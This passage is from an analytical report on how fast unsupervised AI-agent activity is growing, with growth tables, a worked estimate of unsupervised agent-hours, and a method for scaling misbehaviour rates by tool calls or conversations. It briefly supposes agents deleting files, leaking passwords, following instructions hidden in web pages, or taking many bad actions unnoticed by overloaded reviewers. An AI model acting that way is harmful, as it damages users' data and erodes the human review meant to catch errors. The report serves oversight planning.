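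Agents should therefore spread more slowly in work that is hard to check, if people do check it. Perplexity's data suggest that checking does not keep up with output. In 1,000 pairs of sessions where users sent follow-up messages to both products, about 880 messages to Computer asked it to verify something, compared with about 690 for Search. That is 28% more, but Computer ran for nearly 50 times as long as Search in the full sample. Users may have done more checking outside the product, but probably not enough to close the gap.

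Some evidence suggests that other fields can follow coding. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread at Anthropic, sales staff closed more deals per person and the company processed more contracts. These figures measure volume, not quality, and a bad clause in a contract may not cause trouble for years. Anthropic's staff are also not typical users.

Agents will probably spread first to work where a person can judge the result quickly and nothing happens until they accept it, such as research summaries, drafts and spreadsheets. Research and document creation already make up 44% of requests to Computer. When an agent sends emails, moves money or changes patient records, its action takes effect before anyone reviews the result. Requiring approval beforehand is therefore more useful for these tasks than for coding, and removing it to save time would be riskier.

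## How fast unsupervised activity is growing and what limits it

Published growth figures for AI agents range from a 25% rise to a roughly 190-fold one. The table below compares the main ones and converts most of them to a doubling time, which is how long the quantity would take to double at its average rate over the period:

**doubling time = length of period × log 2 / log(growth factor)**

| Unit | Population | Period | Growth | Doubling time | Source |
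|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Codex | Jan 1 – June 1, 2026 | over 5-fold | 2.2 months | Johnston and colleagues |
| Tokens on agentic keys | OpenRouter | Dec 2025 – Nov 2026 | about 190-fold | 1.5 months | OpenRouter |
| All tokens | OpenRouter | Dec 2025 – Nov 2026 | 46-fold | 2.1 months | OpenRouter |
| All requests (estimate) | OpenRouter | Dec 2025 – Nov 2026 | about 13-fold | 3.2 months | Calculated below |
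| Pull requests started by agents | GitHub | March – Sept 2026 | about 6-fold | 2.3 months | Rojas |
| Pull requests co-authored by agents | Critical open-source projects | Sept 2025 – March 2026 | 6-fold | 2.3 months | AI World |
| All commits | GitHub | Year to Sept 2026, against the year before | 2.7-fold | 8.5 months | Rojas |
| Daily agent-hours, 99th percentile | OpenAI staff | April 7 – June 11, 2026 | 1.9-fold | 2.3 months | Johnston and colleagues |
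| Daily agent-hours, 99th percentile | Organizations using Codex | Study's sample period | 1.25-fold | – | Johnston and colleagues |
| Share of users sending a task of over 8 human hours | Individual Codex users | Dec 2025 – May 2026 | 12-fold | 1.4 months | Johnston and colleagues |

Much of the spread in growth factors comes from measuring growth over periods of different lengths. Something that doubles every 2.3 months grows 1.9-fold in two months and 37-fold in a year. Most of the agent measures with a doubling time double about every 1.5 to 2.5 months, although their growth factors range from 1.9 to 190.

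The other differences come from what each figure counts. Tokens grow faster than actions because agents' requests keep getting longer. The agent-hours rows follow one point in the distribution of active users, so they leave out growth from new users. GitHub's commit count includes commits people write by hand, so it understates the growth in agents' work. Shares can't exceed 100%, which limits their growth. In May 2026, 25.6% of individual Codex users sent a very large task, so that share can at most quadruple.

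The growth figure also depends on the baseline. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), agentic keys had produced 8% of tokens a year earlier. If the platform's total grew 39-fold over that year, as it did in the year to the week of November 9, agentic tokens grew about 370-fold, nearly double the headline figure, which uses a baseline two months later.

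A baseline taken from a different count can also distort a growth estimate. Claw Times (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that there were 1 billion commits in 2025, but GitHub's annual report counts 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025. The two figures evidently use different definitions. Dividing the latest annual total of 34.3 billion by 1 billion instead of 12.9 billion would give 34-fold growth instead of 2.7-fold.

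### Where the 190-fold growth came from

Agentic keys on OpenRouter used about 1.0 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 (19% of 5.4 trillion). In the last full week of November 2026 they used about 198 trillion (79% of 250 trillion). Three factors multiply to give each total:

**agentic tokens = all requests × agentic share of requests × tokens per agentic request**

For November, the earlier estimate of 2.3 billion agentic requests a week is 21% of all requests, so the total was about 10.9 billion.

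The December figures require more guesswork. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of earlier OpenRouter traffic. A summary of that study, *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, puts the average request in late 2025 at a little over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. At 6,400 tokens per request, 5.4 trillion tokens is about 840 million requests. Agentic requests were then 11 times as long as human ones. If human requests were already about 3,500 tokens long, as they were in October 2026, agentic ones averaged about 38,500.

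| | Week of Dec 1, 2025 | Last full week of Nov 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 840 million | 10.9 billion | 13-fold |
| Agentic share of requests | 3.2% | 21% | 6.6-fold |
| Tokens per agentic request | 38,500 | 86,200 | 2.2-fold |
| Agentic tokens | 1.0 trillion | 198 trillion | about 190-fold |

On these assumptions, the number of agentic requests grew about 85-fold and their average length a little over twofold. If human requests averaged only 2,000 tokens in December, the number would have grown about 49-fold and the average length 3.9-fold. In both cases, the increase in the number of requests contributed more to growth than the increase in their length.

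PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts, so most of the extra length is probably re-read text. Agents' actions therefore probably grew closer to 85-fold than 190-fold.

The 13-fold growth in all requests combines new customers with heavier use by existing ones, and OpenRouter's data can't separate the two. 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) reports that agentic tokens grew 14-fold between February 6 and August 10, while tokens from human keys grew 2.8-fold. If the growth in human tokens roughly reflects the platform's rising popularity, agentic tokens grew fivefold beyond that. This may overstate the change, because a customer who moves work from a chat window to an agent reduces human tokens and adds agentic ones.

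OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the world's inference, the running of trained models, according to its chief operating officer, cited by 新智元. Larger providers seem to have grown more slowly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put traffic on OpenAI's API at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), an investor report from the third quarter of 2026, puts it at more than 15 billion a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day, which is 2.5-fold growth in less than a year. Google's monthly volume grew from 9.7 trillion tokens to 3.2 quadrillion in the two years to May 2026, an average of 18-fold a year.

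OpenRouter's total grew 46-fold in a year, so much of the 190-fold growth probably reflects the platform and the kind of customer it attracts. Applying the 190-fold figure to AI agents in general would seriously overestimate their growth.

### What happens when a few months become a year

The number of Codex users grew fivefold in five months. That is about 48-fold when annualized (5^(12/5)), but the number would grow that much in a year only if the same pace continued for seven more months.

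The number of Codex users cannot keep growing 48-fold a year for long. Codex had a little over 5 million weekly users at the start of June, up from an estimated 1 million in January. At that rate it would have 48 million in January 2027 and 2.3 billion a year later, over a quarter of the world's population. Emberson found even faster growth in coding-agent use at OpenAI, which was doubling roughly every month. That growth would have to slow sooner, because it would multiply use 4,096-fold in a year.

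The five months also included one-time events. OpenAI launched desktop apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to people on its free and cheapest plans. The count starts on January 1, when many people were on holiday, so the baseline may have been unusually low.

Annualizing can also underestimate growth. Claw Times reports, at third hand from The Information, that agents opened roughly 4 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. The March figure fits GitHub's own data, which is some reason to trust the September figure. Annualizing that growth in March would have given a forecast of about 72 million for September 2026, but the actual number was 110 million.

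Growth on OpenRouter sped up as well, and the last eight full weeks accounted for nearly half of the year's tokens. It is therefore safest to give a growth factor with the dates it covers, and to forecast several scenarios in which growth slows, continues at the same rate or speeds up.

### A worked estimate for unsupervised hours

The figures in the table can only suggest values for the three factors introduced at the start: users, agent-hours per user, and the share of those hours without per-action approval. None of them measures unsupervised agent-hours directly.

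In the earlier example, 1,000 people had 800 unsupervised agent-hours a day. Suppose the number of users grows fivefold, as it did for Codex in early 2026. Hours per user also rise by half, as they did for the heaviest individual users, and the unapproved share rises by a fifth.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 5,000 | ×5 |
| Agent-hours per user per day | 2 | 3 | ×1.5 |
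| Share without per-action approval | 40% | 48% | ×1.2 |
| Unsupervised agent-hours per day | 800 | 7,200 | ×9 |

Multiplying fivefold growth by two modest increases gives ninefold growth. This is only an illustration, and each of the smaller factors could be badly wrong.

The unapproved share is the least well measured factor, and the best data series for Claude Code ends before auto mode became the default in August 2026. If that change raised the share from 40% to 90%, the total would grow 17-fold instead of ninefold. But a share that starts at 40% can grow at most 2.5-fold, to 100%.

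Hours per user are better measured but easier to misuse. The 50% increase comes from the 99th percentile of active users, but the identity uses the average. Newcomers can also pull the average down, as with turn lengths. If the original 1,000 people went from two hours to three and the 4,000 newcomers ran agents for half an hour each, the average would drop to one hour, while total hours would rise to 2.5 times the original level.

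If scripted work, which the published hours leave out, is growing faster than interactive work, all of these estimates are too low.

### Counting exposure in the same unit as the misbehaviour rate

A harm rate measured per conversation can't be scaled up by growth in tokens. Suppose a study finds harmful behaviour in one conversation in 10,000, and people have a million conversations a week with the agent. That makes 100 incidents a week. If token use grows 190-fold over the next year, we can't conclude that there will be 19,000 incidents a week, because the number of conversations may have grown by a different factor.

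If the number of conversations had grown 20-fold, the same calculation would give 2,000. That may be too low, because conversations have also changed. Suppose the average conversation used to contain 10 tool calls and now contains 40. If each call carries the same small risk as before, a conversation is about four times as likely to go wrong, and the total is about 8,000.

| Rate | Growth in exposure | Incidents per week |
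|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | Tokens, ×190 | 19,000 (meaningless) |
| Per conversation | Conversations, ×20 | 2,000 |
| Per tool call | Tool calls, ×80 | 8,000 |

These numbers are invented. The last row is the most defensible, but it still assumes that every step carries the same risk. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may take 30 bad actions in a row, which a person would probably count as one incident.

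Converting a rate per tool call into a rate per request requires data on how often requests lead to tool calls. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports that, for one family of advanced models on OpenRouter, about 55% of requests offered the model tools, and the model used them in 83% of those cases. Roughly 46% of all requests therefore led to a tool call, so the rate per tool call would need to be multiplied by about 0.46 to give a rate per request. For agentic keys, the multiplier is about 0.8. Both multipliers would be higher if they accounted for requests that contain several tool calls.

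The best unit for measuring agent activity depends on the harm. Tool calls are a good unit when the harm is deleted files or leaked passwords. For malicious instructions hidden in web pages, the number of new pages an agent reads tracks the risk more closely, and re-reading a cached page adds little risk. If the concern is that reviewers will miss something, the number of changes per reviewer matters more than either.

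### Falling prices and flattening spending

Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by 84%.

The 84% fall in the average price per token partly reflects a shift to open-weight models, which are usually much cheaper and went from 31% of tokens to 78% in about a year. Closed models still take nearly three quarters of spending, which implies that their average token costs around ten times as much as an open-weight one. Caching lowers the average further. An uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, so if the cached share of input rose from 50% to 85%, the average input price would fall by 54% even if list prices stayed the same. Both effects are stronger for agents. The average price for agentic keys fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early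 January to $0.12 in early November, while the price for human keys only halved, from $0.82 to $0.41.

Spending stopped keeping pace with use in early October. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison, while spending growth rounded to zero. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their costs more urgently.

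The same article gives OpenRouter's estimates of price elasticity, which relates the growth in use to the fall in price. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity ε:

**growth in tokens = (old price / new price)^ε**

| Period in 2026 | Elasticity | Tokens if the price halves | Spending if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 5.5 | ×45 | ×23 |
| Third quarter | 1.6 | ×3.0 | ×1.5 |
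| Fourth quarter, to Nov 16 | 1.2 | ×2.3 | ×1.15 |

The second-quarter figure includes the effects of everything else that changed in those months, such as better models and new customers, as well as price. It is implausible that halving the price alone would make people use 45 times as many tokens. The later decline may mean that those other causes weakened, or that prices fell faster as customers moved to cheap models, so it is weak evidence that people now respond less to lower prices.

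These numbers are relevant to the Jevons paradox, the idea that making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes spending as flat and the price elasticity of demand for tokens as falling closer to zero. Flat spending fits the data, but the elasticity is approaching one. At an elasticity of one, customers use twice as many tokens whenever the price halves, so their spending stays the same, whereas at zero, cheaper tokens would add no activity.

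Spending may be growing faster outside OpenRouter, whose figures exclude subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI companies. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among businesses tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense management company, and cites 13.6-fold growth in Anthropic's sales. These increases may cover different months from OpenRouter's figures, but they suggest that the flat spending on OpenRouter is not typical of the whole market.

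Exposure can grow even when spending is flat, because a fixed budget bought more than six times as many tokens at November's prices as at January's. The extra activity also runs increasingly on cheaper open-weight models, so a misbehaviour rate measured on an expensive closed model may not apply to it.

### What drives growth and what holds it back

Lower prices, better models, product defaults and growing trust all increase unsupervised activity. Defaults and trust have less room to keep doing so, because they mostly affect the share of work that runs without approval, which can't pass 100%. A new default can also raise that share only once for each product, so Anthropic's switch to auto mode, which probably caused a large jump in August, can't cause another next year.

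The number of users is also limited, and programmers are close to the limit. In the JetBrains survey, 90% of professional developers already used coding agents every week. Most new users will have to come from other kinds of work, where use has far more room to grow. PitchBook estimates that agents handle only about 1% of the work exposed to AI. The figure is rough and comes from a firm that writes for investors, but even if the true share were 5%, use could grow 20-fold.

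Agent-hours per user have no obvious ceiling, because one person can run many agents at once. OpenAI's heaviest users reached 71 agent-hours a day in June. Better models add hours by making longer jobs worth attempting. Reusable instructions also add hours. Codex users can save a procedure as a "skill" and have agents repeat it without having to explain it again. The share of active users who invoked at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Within OpenAI the share was 96.2%, so skill use at other organizations could rise much further.

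Johnston and colleagues compare this stage with the early use of electricity in factories. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came decades later, when they put small motors on separate machines and rearranged the floor. Companies may likewise use far more agent time once they reorganize work around agents. The researchers expect this change to be faster because trying a new workflow costs much less than rebuilding a factory.

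Cost is the clearest limit on hours per user. Uber's engineers used up a year's Claude Code budget in four months, according to 新智元. A company in that position can cap usage, which slows activity, or switch to cheaper models, which may let activity continue at the same pace or faster. OpenRouter's data suggest that many customers chose cheaper models.

The human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe limits how much useful software gets produced, but it doesn't necessarily limit agent activity, because agents can keep running when no one has time to read their work. A team that can't keep up may run fewer agents, have other agents do the reviewing, or accept changes with less scrutiny. Only running fewer agents reduces exposure, and accepting changes with less scrutiny increases the risk that a mistake goes undetected.

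These responses are hard to tell apart in pull request data. AI World found that maintainers of critical open-source software were rejecting a smaller share of agents' contributions, and took this as a sign that quality had held up. It may have, but maintainers also had more code to review and more invalid bug reports, and tired reviewers reject less. Having people with enough time recheck a sample of accepted changes would show which explanation is right.

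Cost will probably slow the growth in agent-hours before limited human attention does, because a company notices an overspent budget sooner than a change nobody has read. But falling prices are making cost less of a limit, and nothing comparable is making careful human review cheaper. Agents' activity will most likely keep growing faster than people's capacity to check it, though by smaller multiples than the largest of 2026.
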